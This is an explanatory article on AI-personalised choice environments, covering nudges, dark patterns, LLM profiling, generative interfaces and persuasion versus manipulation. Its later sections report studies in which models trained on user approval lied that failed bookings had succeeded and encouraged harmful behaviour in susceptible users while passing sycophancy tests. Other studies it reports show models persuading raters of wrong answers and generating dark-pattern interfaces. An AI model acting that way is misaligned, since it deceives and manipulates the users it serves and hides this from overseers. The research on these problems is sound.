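# Personalised AI-generated choice environments and the ethics of automated persuasion

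## What is a choice environment, and what changes when AI generates it for one person?

A choice environment is the way options are presented to a person: which ones appear, their order and wording, which one applies if the person does nothing, when the person is asked to choose, and how much effort each option takes. Researchers also call it choice architecture. Ballot papers, supermarket shelves and banking apps are examples. Companies have long adjusted choice environments for their customers as a whole, but with enough data, software can now adjust them for each customer. Language models (AI systems that produce text and code on request) can write the words and build parts of the screen. This kind of automated persuasion raises the ethical question of how free it leaves people to make up their own minds.

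### Nudges, defaults and dark patterns

Much of the vocabulary comes from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *The Cafeteria*, the introduction to their book *Nudge* (2008), describes Carolyn, who runs the food services of a city's schools and finds that she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25% just by rearranging them. Thaler and Sunstein invented both Carolyn and the 25% figure, but her problem is real. She could arrange the food to make the children best off, at random, to match what they would pick anyway, to please the supplier offering the largest bribe, or to maximise profit. If each school drew its own random order, some would end up with worse diets than others, so random placement is less fair than it sounds. Matching what the children would pick "on their own" has a deeper problem, because what they pick depends on the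 order and they may have no preference independent of it.

Carolyn has to put the food somewhere, and its position will influence the children's choices. This is why Thaler and Sunstein hold that no design is neutral. A design can influence people whether or not anyone intends it to. An employer who pays staff every two weeks instead of every month may have no plan for their finances, but the staff may still save more because two months of the year bring a third pay cheque. This doesn't make all arrangements equally good, and Carolyn can still refuse to arrange the food in return for a bribe.

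They define a nudge as any feature of the choice environment that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level therefore counts as a nudge, while banning junk food doesn't. The most familiar kind is the default, the option that takes effect when a person does nothing, such as the ringtone on a new phone. Defaults can have large effects. *The autonomous choice architect* (Mills and Sætra, 2022) cites a 2004 study by Johnson and Goldstein in which making people organ donors by default led to donor rates of around 98–99% in several European countries. Those rates include everyone who never considered the matter, and Mills and Sætra add that most default effects in the literature are less dramatic.

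A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users into choices they did not intend, or that serve the provider at their expense. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused Amazon of using dark patterns to sell Prime, its paid membership. The agency alleged that some checkout buttons did not make clear that pressing them also enrolled the customer, and that cancelling required a multi-page process known inside the company as "Iliad" (Fortune, 2025). Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025 (Ho, 2025). Well-meaning nudges also use wording, defaults and effort, but dark patterns differ in how hard they are to get out of and who benefits. Whether such a design also counts as manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation, which philosophers still dispute.

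### A saver and three funds

A saver opens an investment app to put some money aside each month. The app offers three funds: a low-cost index fund that tracks the whole share market, a bond fund, and a managed fund, whose managers pick shares and which earns the provider the highest fee. The provider can change four things without changing the funds. It can describe the managed fund by its best year or by its costs (wording), put any of the three funds at the top (order), tick one in advance (default), and send its reminder on payday or on the evening after a market fall (timing).

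The saver is fictional, but the app closely follows an illustration in *Hyperpersonalisation* (November 2025), a study by the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator. In that illustration, an investment app gives the same products different prominence and makes some actions easier than others. The app's designer faces the same problem as Carolyn, because even alphabetical order puts one fund first, and an app with nothing ticked in advance favours leaving the money where it is.

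### From the speed hump to the autonomous choice architect

Carolyn's counter looks the same to every child in the queue. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) asks what would happen if the cafeteria rearranged itself for each person who walked in. This would be hard to manage with trays and salad bars, but Susser observes that it is commonplace on websites and apps.

The legal scholar Karen Yeung had already given this a name. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, ambulances included. Google Maps suggests a route, and if the driver ignores the suggestion it works out a new one from the car's new position and live traffic data. Neither forces the driver to do anything. But the map's suggestions adjust continuously to one driver, and Yeung calls a nudge of this sort a hypernudge. Three feedback loops drive it:

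- The person's own behaviour and surroundings alter what that person sees next.
- Data flows back to the choice architect (whoever designs the environment), who can store it and use it for something else.
- Trends across the whole population alter what each individual sees.

For the saver, this means that ignoring a message about bonds changes the next message, that the provider records that the message was ignored, and that whatever worked on other savers affects what this one sees. Scale also matters to Yeung, because a speed hump acts on a vehicle or two at a time, while a change at Facebook can reach millions of people at once. Yeung calls such techniques extraordinarily powerful, but the comparison with Google Maps supports only the narrower claim that they are fast and precise. Experiments are needed to measure how far they change people's decisions.

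Mills and Sætra ask who, or what, adjusts the choice environment. They reduce the choice architect's job to selecting, from a set of possible designs, the one most likely to achieve a given objective. This includes selecting both the option to promote and the technique for promoting it. As they describe it, a machine can do this job, and they call such a machine an autonomous choice architect. Facebook's News Feed was already doing something similar in 2015, when it picked around 300 posts a day for the average user out of some 1,500.

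Mills and Sætra's best illustration is a restaurant. A manager first designs one printed menu. Then the restaurant installs screens that switch from a daytime menu to an evening one at five o'clock, which saves work but changes little else. Finally, it gives each diner a menu on an app, where a learning algorithm arranges the dishes to maximise long-term profit, and nobody at the company can explain why a particular diner got a particular menu. Mills and Sætra insist that people remain responsible even then, because people program the system, decide where to use it, set its objective, choose which parts of the menu it may alter, and shape the data it learns from. Likewise, somebody decided whether the saver's app should maximise fees or the saver's balance in ten years' time, and somebody allowed it to change the default.

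They are less sure that the result should still be called nudging. A nudge is supposed to let people go their own way. If the software responds to each refusal by promptly trying something else, the saver can turn down any one nudge but will keep being nudged.

In Mills and Sætra's 2022 account, people still created the designs, and the machine chose among them.

### From everyone, to segments, to one person

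The AFM distinguishes three degrees of personalisation, which means changing what people see on the basis of information about them or their group. Applied to the saver, they look like this:

| Degree | What the app responds to | Who makes the content | What the saver sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | Nothing about the customer | The provider's staff | The same three funds in the same order as everyone else |
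| Personalisation | The customer's segment, mainly through static data such as age | Mostly staff | The version for, say, customers under 35 without a mortgage |
| Hyperpersonalisation | One customer's behaviour, transactions and situation, in real time | AI selects it and sometimes generates it | An order, default and description for this saver alone, revised as the saver responds |

Marketers call the bottom row a "segment of one". It covers both AI that selects content and AI that generates it, which are rather different systems.

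Selection alone can produce many versions of an app. Suppose the provider's staff write three descriptions of each of the three funds, nine short texts in all. Picking one description per fund gives 27 combinations. The funds can appear in six orders, with four default settings (one per fund, or none), and the reminder can be sent at, say, four different moments. Together, these options give 2,592 versions of the app. But a compliance officer could check every description a saver might see by reading the nine texts in a morning.

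Generation removes that limit, because a model can keep writing new descriptions, including for kinds of customer no copywriter had in mind. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns*, a 2023 book chapter, illustrates the difference with online advertising. Facebook and Google already let advertisers upload several versions of an advert and use software to find the one that gets the most clicks. The chapter then describes a hypothetical system with an open-ended brief that writes its own copy, publishes its own pages and tests variations indefinitely. Dark patterns generally get more clicks than honest designs, so a system that optimises for clicks, with no legal or ethical limits built in, will tend to find them even if nobody instructs it to deceive.

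The cost of each version also falls. Tailoring a message means working out what would suit a person and then producing it. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion*, published in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, calls this the "identification-customization" challenge and argues that generative AI addresses it. Financial firms told the AFM that personalisation needs a large volume of varied content, which their marketing teams have to produce by hand. A model drafts a message in seconds, and each additional one costs almost nothing. The same is increasingly true of generative interfaces, which are pages or tools that a model designs and codes on the spot for one user.

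A chatbot can also answer questions that a library of ready-made texts doesn't cover. A saver who reads that the managed fund had a splendid year, and wonders about the fees, can ask a chatbot and get a reply that addresses that worry. Abels, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *The Governance & Behavioral Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence’s Hypercustomization Capabilities*, use the word "hypercustomization" for responses that adapt dynamically to a person's stated and unstated preferences, and they warn that it can reinforce biases and false beliefs. For example, a chatbot may encourage a taste for risk that a saver has inadvertently revealed. The AFM thinks chatbots could eventually replace the ordinary screens of financial apps altogether.

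Finally, nobody else sees the result. This is partly true of any personalised screen. The AFM points out that customers typically don't know what other customers see, and Susser adds that people stop noticing familiar technology. If the system selects from a library of texts, though, an investigator who has the texts and the selection rule can work out afterwards what the saver saw. A generated description may exist only once. Deceptive Design notes that an AI system can give different answers to the same inputs at different times, so rerunning it won't show what the saver saw, and the investigator needs a copy kept by the provider. The AFM expects to have more content to supervise and to see less of it.

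None of this shows that a version made for one person works better on that person. Suppose the provider brings in a language model and sales of the managed fund go up. The model may simply write well, so that its best description would have sold more to everybody, or sales may have risen because each saver got a different description. Only the second would be a gain from tailoring, which is the advantage of a personalised message or layout over the best single version shown to everyone. That gain could be zero even if the AI were extremely persuasive. The AFM believes personalisation can significantly increase influence, but it also describes the effect on behaviour as often subtle, and weaker on people with strong preferences, which would include a saver who opened the app intending to buy the index fund.

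### How far practice has got

At the end of 2025, most of the financial sector personalised far less than the saver's app does. The AFM spoke to experts, software suppliers and a select group of banks, investment firms and crypto providers, so its picture of the Netherlands is incomplete, but the personalisation it heard about was fairly modest. A bank might show a banner for investment accounts only to customers with at least €30,000. An investment app might vary its list of most-traded shares by country. Some firms also personalised notifications, emails and banners, usually by picking the most relevant message from a library of standard texts. They did not adapt the content or tone to the individual, and generally did not adapt the timing either. Where firms tried AI-written messages, staff wrote the prompts for broad customer segments and decided what to publish.

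For a wider view, the AFM used a Deloitte survey of 349 banks, in which 18% of all banks and 61% of the leaders in digital innovation sent personalised messages. Deloitte's *Digital Banking Maturity 2024* (2024) covered 44 countries and 1,005 functions, from opening an account to closing one. Its Swiss branch describes the method as mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as customers. The percentages measure how many banks send such messages, but not how finely the banks tailor them. A mystery shopper with a new account may also miss anything that depends on years of transactions. And because Deloitte ranks banks by their scores on these functions, its leaders are likely to have more of any given function, including personalised messages.

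The firms gave the AFM several reasons for holding back. Their older systems can't easily combine customer data from different sources, and they don't yet trust AI-generated content without a human check. They also worry that an app that highlights one fund for one customer may legally count as giving financial advice, which brings extra duties. Some feared that customers would find personalisation intrusive. Caution therefore explains part of the gap, and the AFM approves of caution about automated generation. Most of the firms still wanted to personalise more. Progress since then looks slow, at least in Germany, where IT Finanzmagazin's *Banken machen bei KI Fortschritte* (2026) reported in October that banks were building up their AI skills but still struggling to connect AI to their core systems and to personalise their digital services.

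Other industries had adopted personalisation much earlier. The AFM's examples are TikTok's feed, Booking.com's travel suggestions, web shops that recommend what similar customers bought, and Netflix, which personalises even the picture advertising a film, so that one subscriber sees a romantic image and another a funny scene. In all of these, the software mostly selects from clips, hotels, films and other items that already exist and that other people can also look at.

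## How does a language model fit messages, options and interfaces to a user?

Fitting an app to one saver takes four steps. The provider collects data about the saver, and a model turns the data into a profile. A model then writes or selects something to suit that profile, and the saver's response helps determine what appears next. Companies did all of this before language models existed, mostly with purchase records and ready-made texts. A language model can also infer things about people from the ordinary sentences they write, and it can reply with new text and code.

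### Collecting the data

The saver states some facts directly, such as age and income on the sign-up form. Other data comes from behaviour, such as which messages the saver opens and how long the managed fund stays on the screen. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) distinguish explicit signals, which users give knowingly, from implicit ones, which a system picks up from how people write or act. They expect more profiling and intrusion on privacy when a system learns from implicit signals.

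A language model can infer personal traits from the adverts a person is shown. *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025) describes a test in which a model saw only the adverts that had appeared on a person's screen. It guessed gender correctly 76% of the time and age group 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common age group. Income was harder to guess, both for the model and for people.

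Chat histories contain even more information about users, because people explain their circumstances to get useful help. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) point out that asking ChatGPT to plan a holiday gives clues about income, and asking about a medicine gives clues about illness. They also note that OpenAI has introduced adverts based on what the user is talking about.

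### Turning the data into a profile

Monteiro and colleagues distinguish memory, which holds facts that the user stated and the system stored, from inference, which draws conclusions beyond those facts. They built a tool that performs both steps on a person's exported ChatGPT history and shows the results. In their illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note, mentions that she woke up with a fever again, and says she can still send a client some work that evening. The tool records those facts and infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

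The saver's app could do the same if the saver asks the chatbot whether to break into a deposit to pay for a car repair. The app records that the saver asked this, and may infer that the saver has little spare cash and worries about losses. A profile is largely a list of such inferences, and any of them may be wrong even if every stored fact is right.

Models are fairly good at inferring people's circumstances. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of using OpenAI's GPT-4o to infer eight attributes, including age, income, occupation and place of birth, from a person's posts. All three scored between 87% and 89%. However, the people and their posts were synthetic, and the marking was lenient. An age range counted as correct if it contained the right age, and a location could count if only the wider area was right.

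They also tested real people, 208 Reddit users with 93,591 comments between them, but inferred only age and sex. Their own method got 84.6% of the answers right, even after they removed comments in which users stated the answer directly. It typically cited only about 3% of a user's comments as evidence for each answer. A handful of remarks scattered over years can therefore reveal a good deal about a person, even if none of them looks like a disclosure. The Decoder's *GPT-4 can infer your income, location or gender from chats* reported a similar earlier result of up to 85% on Reddit data. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so today's models may well do better.

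Some errors follow stereotypes. Formal writing often comes from older people, so a model that relies on this pattern will be right on average but wrong about a teenager who writes formally. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tests six leading models on texts whose style doesn't match the writer's age, and reports misjudged ages and badly calibrated confidence. Its three texts are enough to show that the error occurs, but give little evidence of how often.

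Personality is much harder to infer. Researchers usually measure it with the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and compare the model's estimate with the person's own questionnaire answers. The results vary a lot with what the model gets to read:

- Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which adults talked about recent experiences. The estimates barely tracked the questionnaires. The best correlation was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.
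- Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three levels on each trait. It beat chance in multiple cases, though not in all. Accuracy reached 61% at best and improved with longer histories, according to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*.
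- Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, had a chatbot hold 20 short conversations with each participant, built around questions chosen to bring out the traits. The correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.58, but only 33 people took part, most of them young and educated.

The last result suggests that a chatbot may learn more about a user by asking questions than by reading what the user happens to mention. For example, the saver's chatbot could ask "How did you feel when the market fell last spring?" instead of waiting for the saver to bring it up.

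Knowing someone's personality also doesn't let a company reliably predict what that person will do. In *Decoding the Human Factor* (2026), models used people's Big Five scores to predict their behaviour in given situations. A model trained for this task was right 48% of the time, up from 42% before that training. But companies may not need to know personality. If the saver has opened three messages about fees and ignored three about past returns, the app can send a fourth about fees without knowing why the saver opened the others.

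### Writing for the profile

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, given the words so far. Kirk and colleagues describe personalisation as adding the user to that condition:

p(next word | words so far) becomes p(next word | words so far, user)

The simplest way to personalise a model's output is to put the user's profile in the prompt. The provider's software might send the model an instruction such as "This customer is 34, rents a flat and has asked twice about fees. Describe the managed fund in 40 words." The customer sees only the description. In the same prompt, the provider can have the model choose the order of the funds, the default and when to send a reminder. If the profile is too long, the software can keep it in a database and retrieve only the parts relevant to the task.

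A developer can also train the model on preference data. People rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The model adapts to one person if that person supplies all the ratings. If thousands of people supply them, it mostly adapts to their average taste, although it can also learn that different kinds of people rate different answers highly.

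### Google's generative interface

In November 2025 Google began offering interfaces that a model designs and codes on request. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2025) announced the feature for the Gemini app, where it is called dynamic view, and for AI Mode in Google Search. Other companies already had related products. *Automating the Application of HCI Principles* (2026) lists v0 from the software company Vercel, which turns a description into interface code, and Anthropic's Artifacts and OpenAI's Canvas, which build documents and interfaces beside a chat.

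*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), the research paper behind Google's feature, describes three additions to an ordinary Gemini model. The first is a server with tools, including web search and image generation. The second is a long set of system instructions, which apply to every request and which the user normally doesn't see. An early version, about 3,000 words long, required the model to build an interactive application even for a question as simple as "what's the time?", check facts by searching, think up about a dozen features and discard the weak ones, and output a complete web page. The third is a set of small programs, called post-processors, that correct common faults in the finished code. The user's browser then displays the page.

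In one example, a parent asked for help teaching arithmetic to a five-year-old who loves basketball. The system built a set of games in which cartoon creatures pass and shoot balls, with addition as "Passing Practice" and subtraction as "Taking Shots". All the personal information came from the request. In the version the paper describes, the model receives the request, the conversation so far, the date and, if the user shares it, the location, but no stored profile. It therefore fits the page to the request, and to the person only as far as the request describes them. The 2025 announcement mentions adapting to more context and to human feedback as a future possibility.

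Leviathan and colleagues compared the generated pages with four alternatives, using a sample of requests people had typed into LMArena, a site for comparing chatbots. Two raters judged each pair.

| Alternative | Raters preferred the generated page | Raters preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Page made by a human expert for that request | 35.3% | 50.0% |
| The model's usual formatted answer | 82.8% | 13.9% |
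| Top Google Search result | 90% | 6.7% |
| Plain text | 97.0% | 3.0% |

The experts were freelance web developers who earned $100 to $130 per page and typically spent three to five hours on each. The model took a minute or two, but the raters didn't experience this wait because they saw finished pages. On a separate set of information-seeking requests, the experts' lead was a little larger (55.5% to 30.0%).

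These are strong results for the format, but they don't measure any gain from tailoring. The raters judged answers to other people's questions, so no page could have been tailored to them individually. Nobody measured whether the pages changed what people believed or bought, either. That could matter because Google's help page *Use visual layout or dynamic view in Gemini Apps* lists "Which new smartphone should I buy and why?" as a prompt to try, and a page that answers this question has to put some phone at the top.

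### Learning from the response

The saver opens the message, ignores it or buys the fund. As in Yeung's feedback loops, this response affects what the saver and similar savers see next. It can also become training data for the model that writes the messages.

If the system always sends the message that currently looks best, it can't learn whether another would have worked better, so designers usually let it try alternatives on some users. Some of the messages a saver receives are therefore partly experiments.

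Training a model on users' responses is slower but changes the model itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. The developer releases a model, collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its users, retrains the model to make well-rated replies more likely, releases the new version, and repeats. They note that user ratings are free, unlike those from professional raters.

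### What tailoring is worth

The system shows each user the version of a message or page with the highest expected reward for the company. The reward might be a click, a sale, a thumbs-up or a sum of money. Formally, the system picks the version *a* that maximises *r(x, a)*, where *x* is what it knows about the user and *r(x, a)* is the expected reward from showing them *a*.

A company that doesn't tailor has to pick one version for everybody, and its best choice is the one with the highest average reward. The gain from tailoring is the difference:

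gain = E[maxₐ r(x, a)] − maxₐ E[r(x, a)]

Here E means the average over all users, and maxₐ means the value for the best version. The first term is the average value when each user gets the version that is best for them. The second is the average value when everyone gets the one version that does best on average. The gain can't be negative if the profiles are correct, because a company that tailors can always send everyone the same version. It is zero if one version is best for everybody.

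Suppose the saver's app has two messages. Message 1 promotes the index fund and message 2 promotes the managed fund. The customers fall into two equal groups, and these are the shares that respond by buying:

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 (index fund) | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Message 2 (managed fund) | 4% | 10% | 7% |

If the app must send everyone the same message, it should send message 1 and get 8%. If it can identify each saver's group, it should send message 1 to group A and message 2 to group B and get 11%, the average of 12% and 10%. The gain from tailoring is 3 percentage points.

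However, the app has to infer which group each saver belongs to, and it is sometimes wrong. Suppose it is right for 75% of the savers in each group. Three quarters of group A then get the message that works on 12% of them, and the other quarter get the one that works on 4%, so the overall success rate in group A is 10%. The same calculation gives 8.5% for group B, and the average for the two groups is 9.25%. With a quarter of the profiles wrong, the firm loses more than half of the gain.

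If a share *p* of the profiles is right, the response rate is 4% + 7% × *p*. This equals the 8% from sending everyone message 1 when *p* is 4/7, or about 57%, and below that tailoring does worse. An app that guessed the groups by tossing a coin would get 7.5%. A firm can avoid this loss by sending everyone message 1, but it has to check how accurate its profiles are to know that it should. The 57% applies only to these numbers, and it isn't directly comparable with the accuracy figures for personality, which come from sorting people into three levels. Still, with profiles that were right 61% of the time, this app would gain only about a quarter of a percentage point.

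Suppose a language model writes a better message, and 11% of both groups respond to it. Without any profiles, the firm now matches the response rate it got from perfectly tailoring the old messages. Adding perfect profiles would raise the rate only to 11.5%, because group A still slightly prefers message 1. The AI has become more persuasive, but the gain from tailoring has fallen from 3 points to half a point. A firm that compared its new AI system with its old single message would see a rise from 8% to 11.5%, and might credit the whole rise to personalisation.

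All of these percentages are invented, and only experiments can show how large the gain is for real messages.

### Changing the reward

So far the app has counted responses. Now the firm returns to the original two messages and counts money instead. It earns €1 whenever someone buys the index fund and €4 whenever someone buys the managed fund.

| Expected earnings per saver | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
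| Message 1 (index fund) | €0.12 | €0.04 |
| Message 2 (managed fund) | €0.16 | €0.40 |

Message 2 now earns the firm the most in both groups, so everyone gets it and tailoring adds nothing. The firm makes 28 cents per saver, up from 26 cents when it sent each group the message it responded to most. The response rate drops from 11% to 7%, and group A now gets a message that works on only a third as many of its savers as the other one did. The savers have not changed, and their profiles are as accurate as before.

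Neither calculation includes the savers' own interests. When the app counted responses, it sent group A a message about the cheaper fund only because that was the one they responded to. A better profile wouldn't fix this, since it would only help the app reach whatever goal the firm had set.

### How harm can arise without anyone intending it

Someone at the firm chose to measure success in euros and could have foreseen the result. But a reward can also go wrong when its designers mean well. They may want savers to be better off in ten years, but they can't wait that long to learn whether a message worked. So they measure what they can observe this week, such as clicks, purchases or satisfaction ratings. These measures often correlate with welfare, but when the two conflict, the system optimises for the measure. Kirk and colleagues do not assume that a model adapted to a user's preferences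 will produce results the user would endorse on reflection, particularly when the system infers those preferences from behaviour.

#### Changing what people want

The calculation above treats the groups as fixed, but messages may also move people from one group to the other. Suppose the app spends a month showing savers in group A stories about star fund managers, which sell nothing, and these savers then respond like group B. The firm gives up 16 cents per saver in that month and earns 24 cents more in every month that follows. A system that maximises earnings from the next message would never choose to show these stories, but one that maximises earnings over a year could find the strategy by trial and error, without being instructed to change anyone's mind. It would have raised its reward by making people's preferences more profitable to satisfy.

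Williams and colleagues cite earlier research on recommender systems, the software that selects posts and videos, as evidence that such incentives exist. They also cite arguments that the problem grows when a system plans further ahead. They tried to test this with longer conversations of up to ten steps, but failed because the training became unstable. The incentive follows mathematically, but how often it affects the behaviour of real systems is much less certain.

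#### Training on approval

The main experiment by Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a model is rewarded for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and gave mostly unproblematic answers. They then trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model.

In one setting, the user asked a chatbot to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In a therapy-like setting, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use. Some simulated users rewarded encouragement and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged them and gave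 everyone else appropriate advice.

This is tailoring as the formula defines it. The user's background is *x*, the reply is *a*, the thumbs-up is *r*, and the model gets the highest total reward by treating the 2% differently. The tailoring is also hard to detect, since the model trained with 2% of such users scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent it. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings but began talking users out of booking.

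The experiment is limited because Williams and colleagues used simulated users and a model that was small even in 2024. Testing real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The prompts that generated the susceptible users asked for hints that they were gullible, although the researchers report that the result doesn't depend on that clue. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same period, in which training on human ratings taught models to convince their human raters of wrong answers. Later, Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer and more empathetic. According to *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), those models became more sycophantic and less reliable, especially with users who expressed vulnerability. This supports the general worry, but it doesn't show that any company's chatbot has learned to single out a susceptible minority.

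#### Dark patterns that nobody requested

Models that write code can introduce dark patterns without any training on users' responses. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, asked four models for 15 common parts of an online shop, such as a search box, a shopping cart and a page for cancelling a membership. They examined the 1,080 resulting designs by hand and found at least one dark pattern in 55.8% of them. Every banner advertising current deals had one, while only 5.6% of the search boxes did.

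The instructions affected how often the models produced dark patterns. When the instructions didn't mention anyone's interests, 52.5% of the designs contained one. This rose to 68.3% when the researchers told the models to follow nine ordinary business goals, such as maximising sales and reducing abandoned carts, none of which mentioned deceiving anyone. When they told the models to follow usability principles instead, the figure was 46.7%, but the difference from the baseline may be due to chance.

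The count uses a broad definition of a dark pattern. The researchers included brightly coloured buttons when the model's output described the colour as a way to create urgency or a positive feeling. They also included sign-up forms without a privacy notice, although a shop might put the notice elsewhere on the page. Together these make up about a third of the instances. Others are harder to excuse, such as cancellation pages that offered only to pause the membership and shopping carts with no way to remove an item. A stricter count would be lower, but still well above zero.

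Chen and colleagues then tried to correct the problem in a smaller test with two of the models. The share fell from 54.2% to 48.6% with a plain instruction to avoid deceptive design, and to 38.9% with a list of human values such as trust, privacy and informed consent. Neither drop was statistically significant. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Users don't reliably catch what the designer misses. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted dark patterns into real shopping websites and watched 29 people use them. The participants avoided fake reviews and guilt-inducing buttons more than 85% of the time, but avoided preselected options, confusing wording and hidden information less than half of the time. Hidden information was also one of the most common faults in the designs that Chen and colleagues collected.

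The models did not tailor any of those shop designs to a particular customer, so the study shows what they produce by default, not what tailoring adds. But if a model builds a faulty page for one visitor, that visitor may see it before any designer has checked it.

#### Dark patterns in conversation

A chatbot can steer users through its wording, much as a website can by hiding a button. Shi and colleagues define dark patterns in language models as manipulative or deceptive ways of interacting that steer people towards beliefs or actions they might not otherwise adopt. Their definition includes patterns that emerge from training without being designed, although philosophers disagree about whether unintended influence counts as manipulation. They sort the patterns into five categories: distorting what users believe, prolonging the conversation, steering decisions, extracting private information,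 and obscuring where an answer came from or how reliable it is.

They then showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one containing a dark pattern. Participants readily noticed when a chatbot claimed false authority, pushed a commercial agenda or asked intrusive questions. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, which looked like normal chatbot behaviour. The saver would probably object if the investment app's chatbot pretended to be a licensed adviser, but might not notice if it praised every question about the managed fund. Some participants recognised a manipulative reply and preferred it anyway, because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. In a system that trains on user ratings, their high ratings would make such replies more common.

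## What separates persuasion from manipulation?

Trying to influence someone isn't wrong in itself. Sunstein (2015) points out in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* that a passenger who warns a driver of a crash changes what the driver does without manipulating them. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation bypasses their capacity to decide for reasons, exploits its weak points or disregards it. Philosophers disagree about which of these three features matters most, and whether the saver's app counts as manipulative depends on whose definition is used.

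### Four versions of the app

In each version, the provider wants the saver to buy the managed fund.

- Climate message: the saver once told the chatbot that climate change worries them. The app points out, correctly, that the managed fund holds no oil companies, and it states the fund's fee in the same message.
- Rushed default: the saver is tapping through the screens quickly. The app infers that they are in a hurry and ticks the managed fund in advance.
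- Low-mood reminder: the app infers from the saver's messages that they are feeling low, and sends a reminder to invest that evening.
- Commission ranking: under the heading "Top funds", the app lists the funds in order of the commission that the provider earns on each. It doesn't mention the commission. Every customer sees the same list.

### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The weakness may be common, such as a habit of following the crowd, or personal, such as a particular fear. The influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected the decision.

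Susser and colleagues' best argument comes from comparing manipulation with persuasion and coercion. Coercion leaves someone with only one reasonable option, as when a robber demands a wallet at gunpoint. Persuasion is almost always acceptable and coercion almost never is, but people usually know when they are being persuaded or coerced and can take it into account. People who learn of an influence only afterwards feel played, and this can happen even when the influence creates no false belief. Susser and colleagues think that putting healthy food at eye level, as Carolyn might, is plausibly manipulative, while a nutrition label isn't.

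Researchers still use this kind of definition for AI. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from the user.

However, some manipulation is open. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt-trip others openly have usually tried and failed to hide their influence. This doesn't fit Mike, who isn't trying to hide anything and thinks Janice ought to feel guilty.

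Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on what the victim notices. Under it, a salesman has not manipulated a car buyer who sees through his appeal to pride, even though he would have done the same to a more gullible customer. Klenk worries that this leaves victims partly to blame for failing to notice, and encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators. Susser and colleagues can reply that the salesman attempted to manipulate the buyer, and an attempt can be wrong even if it fails. This reply covers the salesman's case but not Mike's. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation, which seems about right.

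### Too little reflection

Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Subliminal advertising is a clear case because it bypasses reflection altogether. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, so guilt trips can count too. One of Sunstein's examples is a parent who presses an adult child to visit by wondering aloud how much longer he will live. This account is attractive because it explains why manipulation feels insulting. The manipulator doesn't let people weigh the costs and benefits on their own terms.

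Without the word "sufficiently", a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. But the word also lets two people agree on every fact about a message and still disagree about whether it is manipulative. Sunstein accepts this, and discusses messages that emphasise losses instead of gains. A public campaign can tell people how much money they will lose by not saving energy, and Sunstein thinks this probably isn't manipulation, because they can still assess the overall effects. But when American banks urged customers not to "lose" their overdraft protection, an expensive service that the banks wanted to sell, Sunstein counts it as manipulation. He judges the two cases differently because of the context and the banks' self-interest, although the technique was much the same.

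Another difficulty is that people do many things well without deliberating. A host who plays lively music to get guests dancing bypasses their reflection but hardly manipulates them. Klenk makes this objection in general terms, and Sunstein concedes that properly automatic judgements, such as being attracted to a food, complicate the definition.

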